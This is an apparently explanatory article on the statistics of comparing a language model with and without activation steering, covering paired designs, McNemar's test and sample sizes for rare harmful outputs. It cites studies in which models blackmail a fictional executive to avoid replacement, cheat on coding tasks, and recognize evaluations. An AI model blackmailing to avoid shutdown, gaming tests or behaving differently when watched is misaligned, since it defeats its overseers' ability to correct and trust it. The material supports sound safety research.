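# Paired and Variance-Reducing Designs for Comparing a Language Model With and Without an Internal Intervention

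## What is being compared, and why rare harm is expensive to measure

To compare a language model with and without an internal intervention, researchers run it in two conditions, with the same prompt and the same weights (the parameters that result from training). In one condition they change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and in the other they leave them alone. If the change makes harmful responses more or less frequent, the researchers have evidence that the internal feature they altered helps produce the harm rather than merely accompanying it.

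Safety training has made many harmful responses uncommon, so comparing their frequency with and without an intervention requires many sampled responses. With too few, both counts are very low and hard to tell apart. To address this, researchers can match the two conditions more closely or measure something other than a count of harmful responses.

### How a model writes, and how researchers intervene

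A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The model takes the prompt and the text so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws a special token that ends the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different responses, and a harmful one may appear among thousands of harmless ones.

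A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs of the same prompt, though in principle it should not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and therefore the result.

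A language model processes the prompt through many layers to compute token probabilities. At each layer, it has a vector of activations for each token. Most of the interventions discussed here act on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Steering adds a fixed vector v to these activations, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, where α is the chosen strength. A positive α amplifies the concept that v stands for, and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers commonly build v by taking the average activation on examples that show the concept and subtracting the average on examples that do not. They also choose where to add it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added its vector at layer 40, at every token position, while the model was generating text. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) changes the activations of the prompt tokens.

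Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction v wherever researchers apply it. With v scaled to length one, the activation h becomes h − (v·h)v, where v·h measures how much of h lies along v.

Steering and ablation test different claims. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use steering to test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as complementary evidence that the behaviour needs it. They steered two small open models towards refusing harmless requests, and ablated directions while the models responded to harmful ones. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction was enough both to induce refusal and to suppress it. For refusals that followed a general instruction to decline everything, even five directions together did not give reliable control, so "the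 refusal direction" is not an adequate description in every setting.

Wang and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the response was still coherent. This matters because gibberish is rarely harmful, so an intervention that breaks the model will also lower its harm rate. In one of the models, ablating three or five directions began to damage the text. Subtler side effects are also common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and often found unintended changes. A fall in harm after an intervention therefore shows that the intervention had an effect, but not that it worked through the concept the vector is named after.

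### The quantity sought

The harm rate for a single prompt is the probability that a judge, usually another language model, will label a sampled response harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a query this way in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For harmful requests, they used a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A stricter or looser cut-off would have given a different harm rate for the same responses. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the elicitation method, the scoring rule and the sampling settings. All three have to stay the same with and without the intervention.

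Write pᵢ(with) for the harm rate on prompt i with the intervention and pᵢ(without) for the rate on the same prompt without it. Over a stated set of N prompts, the effect of the intervention is

Δ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [pᵢ(with) − pᵢ(without)].

A negative Δ means that the intervention reduced harm on average, but not necessarily on every prompt. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), steering vectors built the standard way push behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs. A Δ near zero can therefore come from an intervention that has no effect, or from one that has large effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

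The "stated set" may be exactly these N prompts or the much larger population of requests they are supposed to represent. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes this distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score across all similar questions. The two need different calculations of uncertainty. A claim about the wider population is more uncertain because a different selection of prompts might have given a different answer.

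### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Researchers estimate a harm rate by sampling responses and dividing the number of harmful ones by the total. Repeating this with fresh random draws would give a slightly different estimate, and the standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and the true rate. For n independent responses and a true rate p, it equals √(p(1−p)/n), so halving it requires four times as many responses.

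A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured value to 1.96 above it. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. People often misinterpret this percentage. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found persistent misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training, including the belief that the percentage is the probability that the true value lies in a particular interval.

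The usual method also fails when harm is rare. If a sample contains no harmful responses, the method gives a standard error of zero, as though the harm rate were known to be zero. Exact methods avoid this problem. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is still 0.57%.

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for calculating the number of prompts needed from these choices, the effect size and the variance. Existing benchmarks often have far too few prompts. Kaur simulated a comparison on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, in which the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. The simulated experiment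 detected the fall only 22.6% of the time. With power that low, an experiment will probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the intervention works.

### Prompt variance and sampling variance

The standard error is calculated from the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a measured harm rate has two sources. Prompts differ in how much harm they elicit, which creates prompt variance. Responses to the same prompt also differ because the sampler draws tokens at random, and this creates sampling variance. Miller shows that the total variance is the sum of the two.

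For example, suppose three prompts have harm rates of 0%, 10% and 50%, for an average of 20%. A single yes-or-no response with rate p has a sampling variance of p(1−p).

| Prompt | Harm rate | Squared distance from the average rate | Sampling variance of one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 20% | 0.047 (prompt variance) | 0.113 (sampling variance) |

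The total variance is 0.16. Averaging ten responses per prompt reduces the sampling variance to a tenth, about 0.011, but leaves the prompt variance at 0.047, so the total falls by a factor of less than three. Using ten times as many prompts, with one response each, would reduce the variance of the overall average by a factor of ten. That tenfold reduction holds if the prompts represent a wider population. If A, B and C are the only prompts of interest and researchers sample each equally often, the differences between them are part of what is measured, and only sampling variance makes the answer uncertain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this narrower reading for cases such as a driving theory test with published questions, but warns against it for most benchmarks.

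When harm is rare, the variance can come mostly from sampling or mostly from differences between prompts. If the three rates were instead 0%, 0% and 0.3%, the average would be 0.1%, and nearly all of the variance of a single response would come from sampling, with about 0.2% coming from differences between prompts. But an average of 0.1% could also come from one prompt in a thousand that produces harm every time while the others never do, and then there would be no sampling variance. Harm rates vary widely between real prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, would respond harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes roughly once in eight million samples. For the most harmful of 25 paraphrases of that question, they estimated a rate of 28%.

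Confusing the two sources can make a result look far more precise than it is. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The 1,640 responses are not 1,640 independent pieces of evidence, since on one of the four prompts about half of the sampled responses showed the problem. The card gives only a rate per prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

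### A harm rate of 0.1%, halved

If a model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time, averaged over a set of prompts, and an intervention halves that rate to 0.05%, the relative effect is large. A safety team would want to know about an internal feature that accounted for half of a model's harmful behaviour.

If researchers collect 1,000 independent responses in each condition, they should expect about one harmful response from the untouched model and none or one from the model with the intervention. The untouched model will produce no harm in 37% of such experiments, and the altered model will produce none in 61%. The two conditions will come out in the correct order less than half of the time, with the remaining experiments ending in ties or reversals. Kaur uses the same two rates and reaches a similar conclusion for a single model. After 520 prompts with no harm, the higher rate is still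 0.77 times as well supported as the lower one, where 1 would mean no evidence either way.

The obvious remedy is to sample more responses, but the number required can be very large. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests for their reference estimates, or more than three million responses per model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 plain samples for a reference estimate of how often a model writes a toxic story. Those figures are for one condition, whereas a comparison needs two and has to resolve the difference between their rates, which in the running example is only half the larger rate.

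### What researchers can hold equal or replace

Researchers can change four features of the experiment so that they need fewer samples. They can give both conditions the same prompts, so that neither gets an easier set. They can use the same random numbers to draw tokens in both, so that the two responses tend to stay identical until the intervention changes a draw. In long tasks, where the model acts as an agent over many steps, they can start both conditions from the same saved state shortly before the decision of interest. They can also measure a log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text, instead of counting outcomes. They can compute it even for a harmful answer that the model almost never writes.

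Each of these aims to reduce variance but must also be checked for bias. Variance is the scatter in repeated measurements, which narrows with more data. Bias is an error in the average, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but all wrong. Sharing random numbers does not bias the estimated difference in harm rates because, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, it changes which responses are paired but not the distribution of responses in each condition.

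Lowering the temperature is not a valid way to reduce variance, because it can change the average score being estimated. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one, so its average score is two thirds. Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but it also turns every chance above one half into a certainty and every chance below one half into zero, which raises the average to three quarters.

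Greedy decoding usually understates rare harm. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests that Angell and colleagues tried. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Greedy decoding is still useful for isolating the effect of an intervention on the model's top-ranked choice at each step. The steering experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* used it so that any difference between outputs would come from the steering strength alone, and included a run at strength zero to catch discrepancies between the software that produced the original responses and the software used for steering. But if an intervention cut the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, this design would most likely show no harm in either condition, and the measured difference would be zero.

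## Separate random samples in each condition: emotion vectors in a blackmail test

The simplest way to compare two conditions is to sample one set of responses from the untouched model and a separate set from the model with the intervention, then subtract one harm rate from the other. Nothing links a response in one set to any particular response in the other, so the random errors in the two rates are independent and their variances add. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the general formula for the standard error of such a difference. For yes-or-no outcomes with n responses in each condition, it becomes

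SE = √([p(1−p) + q(1−q)]/n),

where p is the harm rate without the intervention and q the rate with it. If p and q are close, this is about 1.4 times the standard error of either rate alone.

### Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used steering to test whether internal representations of emotions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted a vector for each emotion. To check that the vectors responded to more than surface wording, they varied a single number in a prompt, the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became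 more active and the "calm" vector less active.

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails show that another AI system will soon replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. The model can use the affair as leverage to avoid being replaced. The scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 samples.

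The "desperate" vector became most active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers steered with the vector to see whether the behaviour would change. Without steering, the model blackmailed 22% of the time across a suite of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The text of Anthropic's summary gives the direction of these effects but not the number of responses behind them. A Russian-language news report, The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, puts the rate under amplified desperation at 72%. The same two vectors had similar effects on coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. The Insider reports that amplifying "desperate" raised the cheating rate on these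 tasks from 5% to 70%.

The "anger" vector had a less simple effect. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail would make that look like an improvement. An experiment that tried only one strength could have concluded that anger steering increases blackmail or that it reduces it, depending on the strength.

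The 22% baseline comes from an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The released model's blackmail rate in these tests is near zero, which *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes to training on artificial scenarios similar to the test. Detecting a reduction in the released model would take many more samples, because its rate has little room to fall.

### A replication with 100 trials per condition

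*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work with Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google. The researchers built vectors for the same 171 emotions, this time from 171,000 stories written by another Google model, and used them to steer the model at layer 40 of 60. They ran one version of the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions. The table adds the standard error of each difference from the baseline, and z, the difference divided by its standard error. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

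| Condition | Blackmail in 100 trials | Difference from baseline | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 82 | −4 points | 5.2 points | −0.8 |
| No steering | 86 | | | |
| "Desperate" added | 89 | +3 points | 4.7 points | 0.6 |
| "Calm" subtracted | 91 | +5 points | 4.5 points | 1.1 |

No steered condition differs significantly from the baseline. The write-up relies instead on the nine-point spread between the lowest and highest rates, which it says "demonstrates causal influence" of the vectors on behaviour. *Gemotions*, the project's description of its data and code, makes the same claim.

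The difference between 82 and 91 has a standard error of √((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.91 × 0.09)/100), or 4.8 points, so z is 1.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 18.4 points, which just includes zero. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence because it uses the lowest and highest of four rates, which would differ somewhat by chance. A chi-squared test of all four rates together gives a p-value of about 0.25, meaning that four sets of 100 trials from the same unsteered model would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

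The write-up also notes that the rates moved in the expected directions, but this is weak evidence too. If the vectors did nothing, all 24 rankings of the four conditions would be equally likely, ignoring ties. Two of these put "calm" below the baseline and the other two conditions above it, so the expected pattern would occur by chance one time in twelve.

The write-up suggests that removing inhibition may increase blackmail more than adding motivation does, since subtracting "calm" raised the blackmail rate by five points and adding "desperate" raised it by three. That comparison rests on 91 blackmail responses against 89. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 3,500 trials per condition.

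The experiment was too small to show whether the vectors have an effect, and the interval also allows for a difference of 18 points. If the true rates were 82% and 91%, an experiment with 100 trials per condition would reach significance a little less than half the time. If they were 86% and 89%, it would reach significance about one time in ten.

Two features of the experiment's code raise further doubts that more trials would not remove. The first is the scoring, which counts a response as blackmail if it contains at least two phrases from a list, and more of those than phrases that suggest cooperation. The list includes "affair" and "leverage", so the response "I will not use the affair as leverage" could be counted as blackmail. This may have inflated the 86% baseline.

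The other concerns the steering code, which adds a vector only when the model is processing a sequence longer than the prompt. Text-generation software normally processes the prompt once, stores the result and then handles one new token at a time, so no step would meet that condition. If the trials ran with these usual settings, the code never added the vectors, and all four conditions tested the same unsteered model. The counts are consistent with that.

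*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* reports another replication, on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from the same family, with only 15 to 20 runs per condition. It used a single "desperate versus calm" direction built from 20 pairs of sentences. The model blackmailed in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. These percentages fit 10, 2 and 12 runs out of 15. On those counts, Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.008 for calm and 0.68 for desperation, each compared with no steering. Fifteen runs per condition were enough to detect a fall of more than 50 percentage points, but too few to tell whether the 13-point rise came from steering or chance. At double the strength, steering towards desperation reduced blackmail to zero, but only because nearly all of the output was incoherent.

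### How many responses the plain design needs

Researchers can calculate how many responses they need in advance if they can guess the two rates. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would miss significance. For 80% of experiments to reach it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. Both multipliers come from the normal curve, and *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size for medical researchers, lists them among its conventional values.

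The true difference therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors:

|p − q| = 2.80 × √([p(1−p) + q(1−q)]/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of responses in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p(1−p) + q(1−q)]/(p − q)².

*Genetic background and immune response in paracoccidioidomycosis*, a review of genetic studies of a fungal infection, uses this formula and calls it the classical one for comparing two independent proportions. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives the constant more precisely as 7.849.

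| Harm rate without intervention | Harm rate with intervention | Responses per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 72% | 12 |
| 22% | 11% | 175 |
| 86% | 89% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

The first row uses the rates that The Insider reported for Claude. The normal curve is a rough guide with so few responses, and an exact test would need somewhat more than 12. Even so, separate samples can detect an effect of that size with few responses, and matching the two conditions more closely would not reduce the number by much. The third row uses the gap between the baseline and the "desperate" condition in the Gemma replication, which would have needed about 19 times as many trials to detect it.

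The running example, a harm rate of 0.1% that an intervention cuts in half, needs 47,000 responses in each condition, or 94,000 in total. Researchers should expect about 47 harmful responses from the untouched model and 23 or 24 from the altered one. They have to sample the other 93,900 or so, which are harmless, to find the 70 that are informative. For rare harm, the number of responses needed in each condition to detect a halving is roughly 47 divided by the baseline rate, so a baseline one-tenth as high requires ten times as many responses.

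Detecting the effect of amplifying a concept can take far fewer responses than detecting the effect of suppressing it. If a vector raised the harm rate from 0.1% to 10%, about 73 responses per condition would be enough. Suppression can't lower the rate by more than the baseline, so at a baseline of 0.1%, even an intervention that eliminated the harm completely would need about 7,800 responses per condition. Amplification cannot replace suppression experiments, however, because it tests only whether a concept is sufficient for harm, and the more important question for safety is usually whether the model's ordinary harm depends on the concept.

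The formula also assumes independent responses, such as one response to each of 47,000 different prompts. With 1,000 responses to each of 47 prompts, it would leave out most of the prompt variance. Statisticians can increase the standard error to allow for groups of related responses, but in simulations Bowyer and colleagues found that, with little data, the corrected intervals still contained the true rate less often than they should.

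### When no response is harmful

An experiment that finds no harmful responses still puts a limit on how high the harm rate could plausibly be.

If the true harm rate is π, the probability that n independent responses are all harmless is (1−π)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of π that makes this probability 5%, because with any higher rate a run of n harmless responses would be less likely than that. Solving (1−π)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

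π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small clinical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 responses the limit is close to 3/n. In drug safety, where this shortcut has the name "rule of 3", researchers use it to limit the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can lead to paradoxical results, in which a side effect that nobody has observed appears more frequent than it really is. The limit depends entirely on how many patients the trial had, so a small trial of a perfectly safe drug still gives a high one.

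The same caution applies to tests of language models. *From 8B to Frontier* reports a study of 22 models in the blackmail scenario and two others, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed anyone, and the study classed it as "immune". With no blackmail in 100 runs, the rate under any one set of instructions could still be as high as 3%. Pooling the five sets of instructions gives 500 runs and lowers the limit on the average rate to 0.6%, which is still six times the baseline in the running example. The limit also applies only to the scenario as tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the scenario as a test and might behave differently in a situation it took to be real.

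In the running example, 1,000 harmless responses in a row from the altered model would give an upper limit of 0.3%, three times the true rate of the untouched model. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such responses, and lowering it to 0.05% would take about 6,000.

Intervals based on the normal curve fail at such counts, because the estimated standard error is zero when no response is harmful. If neither condition produces any harm, the interval for the difference runs from zero to zero, which would wrongly imply that the experiment had proved the intervention has no effect. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, has the same problem, because every sample drawn from 1,000 harmless responses is also harmless.

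Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are consistent with the observed count, using the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior assumption, such as that all rates are equally likely, and updates it with the data. The paper also discusses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval but considers it wider than necessary. The 95% intervals for 1,000 responses are as follows.

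| Method | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0% to 0% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% |

The two upper limits in the middle column are higher than the 0.3% from the 3/n rule because these intervals split the 5% risk of error between both ends, while the rule puts all of it at the upper end.

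Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy was spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal-curve 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The interval does much worse when harm is rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and researchers sample 1,000 responses, it contains the true rate only 63% of the time, and nearly all of the misses are experiments that found no harm. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. The title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against the normal curve for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but even 1,000 responses are too few here, because the method's accuracy depends on the number of harmful responses and a sample this size contains only about one on average.

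An exact calculation also shows that finding no harmful responses in one condition is, by itself, weak evidence of a difference. Suppose that the untouched model gives k harmful responses and the altered model gives none, from equally large samples. If the intervention did nothing, each harmful response would be equally likely to come from either condition, and the probability that all k came from the same one would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This is 6.3% for five harmful responses and 3.1% for six, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the untouched model gives at least six. If its harm rate is 0.1%, it would give six or more harmful responses out of 1,000 in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

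## The same prompts in both conditions: steering on 200 harmful requests

Researchers can give both conditions the same prompts and compare the two responses to each one. Both conditions then include the same easy and hard requests, such as those the model nearly always refuses, so differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel when one result is subtracted from the other.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this design to test whether an internal representation of being evaluated affects how a model responds to harmful requests. They built a steering vector from the difference between a model's average activations on text from evaluations and on text from ordinary use. They added it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once, with a strength of 0.8 in either direction, and ran the model on 200 harmful requests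 from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful response, by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. A random control vector at the same layers and strength lowered the rate by 2.5 points.

The steered model still did nearly as well on two tests of general ability. At the positive strength, its score fell from 84.8% to 81.8% on a set of school maths problems and from 61.4% to 60.2% on a general knowledge test.

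It is odd, however, that steering towards "evaluation" increased compliance with harmful requests. In a separate experiment on 35 models, Nayan and colleagues added text to the prompt saying that a grader would assess the response, and this lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points. The vector may therefore represent something other than a belief about being tested, such as the format of benchmark questions, which the same study found to account for much of the models' apparent ability to recognize tests.

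### McNemar's test

Nayan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0003 for the 7.5-point shift, using McNemar's test, the standard test for yes-or-no outcomes in matched pairs. Each pair here consists of the steered and unsteered responses to one request. Only discordant pairs, in which exactly one response is harmful, affect the difference between the two harm rates.

Let b be the number of requests on which only the steered response is harmful, and c the number on which only the unsteered response is. The difference in harm rates is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of requests. If steering had no effect, each of the b + c discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so the exact test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. With many discordant pairs, researchers often use a chi-squared approximation instead.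 *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), which used McNemar's test to measure how much a malicious agent damages the work of a team of coding agents, switches to the approximation at 25 discordant pairs.

A shift of 7.5 points on 200 requests means b − c = 15. Nayan and colleagues do not report b and c separately, but the p-value limits their possible values.

| Became harmful (b) | Became harmless (c) | Exact test | Chi-squared with continuity correction |
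|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |

The exact test gives 0.0003 only for 16 against 1. The chi-squared test without the correction also implies 16 against 1, while the corrected version implies 15 against 0. Steering most likely changed the outcome on 17 requests, 16 of them for the worse, but this is an inference from the p-value.

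Treating the two harm rates as if they came from separate samples would have given a much weaker result. Nayan and colleagues do not report the unsteered harm rate for this experiment, but the average across the 35 models in their other experiment was 18%. If Llama's unsteered rate was also 18%, steering raised the number of harmful responses from 36 to 51. For separate samples, that difference has a standard error of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.07. The paired standard error, with 16 responses becoming harmful and 1 becoming harmless, is 2.0 points, so pairing would have reduced the variance to about a quarter of its separate-samples value.

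The lopsided split also suggests that random sampling caused few of the changes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often safety verdicts change between random seeds, and reports an average flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Random flips go in both directions, so they would have produced more than one request that became harmless. If the counts were 16 and 1, Nayan and colleagues probably used greedy decoding or a low temperature, although they do not state their decoding settings. Their result would then describe the model's most probable responses and provide little evidence about harm that occurs once in a thousand samples.

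The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many prompts an experiment includes. Six are enough if they all go the same way, by the same calculation that required six harmful responses against none in separate samples. Each pair that goes the other way raises the number needed in the main direction by about two, to 8 against 1, 10 against 2 or 12 against 3. The random vector in the HarmBench experiment changed the outcome on a net five requests, so its effect could not have been significant however the discordant pairs were split.

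These p-values apply to a single planned test, but researchers who steer a model usually try several layers, strengths and vectors. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, one comparison had an uncorrected p-value of 0.021 in the wrong direction, with the malicious agent apparently improving the team's code. The study corrected for ten tests at a time to guard against such results. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models in all 15 possible pairs. Five differences were significant at the 5% level before correction, and three after.

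### The variance of a paired difference

McNemar's test uses one response per prompt in each condition. With several responses per prompt, researchers can calculate a harm rate for each prompt in each condition and subtract one rate from the other.

Suppose there are N prompts, with K responses to each in each condition. Let pᵢ be the true harm rate on prompt i without the intervention and qᵢ the rate with it, so the true effect on that prompt is dᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. The measured effect differs from dᵢ because of random sampling. If the two sets of responses are independent, the variances of their errors add, and the sampling variance on prompt i is [pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + qᵢ(1−qᵢ)]/K. The true effect also varies from prompt to prompt, with variance Var(d). The variance of the average measured effect over all N prompts is therefore

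(1/N) × {Var(d) + E[p(1−p) + q(1−q)]/K},

where E stands for the average over prompts. Miller derives this formula for comparing two models, and it applies equally to one model in two conditions.

The benefit of pairing is in the first term. By the usual rule for the variance of a difference,

Var(d) = Var(p) + Var(q) − 2Cov(p, q).

The covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive if prompts that elicit more harm without the intervention also tend to elicit more harm with it. Two separate sets of prompts would leave Var(p) + Var(q) in the formula, so pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2Cov(p, q)/N. Pairing doesn't change the sampling variance, because the random draws in the two conditions are still independent. Reducing the sampling variance requires more responses or shared random numbers.

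The three prompts from the earlier explanation of prompt variance, with harm rates of 0%, 10% and 50%, show how the terms combine. Suppose they represent a wider population and an intervention halves each rate. The table gives the variance per prompt, before dividing by N.

| | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.250 | 0.078 |
| Same prompts | 0.203 | 0.031 |

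With one response per prompt, pairing removes only 19% of the variance, because most of the variance comes from sampling. With ten responses per prompt, it removes 60%. Repeated sampling also removes a larger share of the variance when the prompts are paired, because pairing cancels the large differences in difficulty between prompts, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

Researchers can calculate the standard error without estimating the covariance separately by dividing the standard deviation of the N per-prompt differences by √N. If both conditions already used the same prompts, this requires no extra data, and Miller calls the variance reduction "free". Applying the formula for separate samples to such data makes the result look less certain than it is.

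### What pairing and repeated sampling save

Miller gives the example of a benchmark on which two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. If there is no sampling noise, pairing reduces the variance by a third. Mandujano Reyes found a similar reduction in real data. On 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.28, which cuts the variance by roughly a third. This made little practical difference, since five of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without pairing.

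Wang measured paired prompt variance and paired sampling variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and the sampling variance was usually larger. Models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing removes most of the prompt variance and leaves sampling variance as the main source of noise. Averaging several responses to each question then improves precision much further. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show this for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy.

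| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 6% | 11% |
| Separate samples, averaged responses | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Either method alone reduces the standard error by about a third. Together they reduce it by a factor of three or more.

The gain can be larger for two versions of the same model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software engineering problems. The choice of problems contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as the sampling of responses. Wang calculated that averaging 36 responses per problem would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one response. A model with and without a steering vector is at least as similar as two such training runs, so its paired prompt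 variance, Var(d), may also be small. But Var(d) will be large if steering increases harm on some prompts and reduces it on others, even when the average effect is near zero.

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct and incorrect answers. The relative size of sampling variance and prompt variance also depends on the sampling settings. On a code reasoning benchmark, sampling variance was larger than prompt variance at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

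Before choosing N and K, researchers need a rough estimate of each part of the variance, which a pilot experiment can provide. The spread of the measured differences across prompts overstates Var(d) because it includes the sampling variance that remains after averaging K responses, so researchers have to subtract that variance. When Wang omitted this correction on a set of maths problems with five responses each, the estimate of paired prompt variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not reduce the error, because every question has the same kind of bias.

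The number of prompts required for 80% power is then

N = 7.85 × {Var(d) + E[p(1−p) + q(1−q)]/K}/Δ²,

where Δ is the average effect to detect. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Paraphrases and repeated responses

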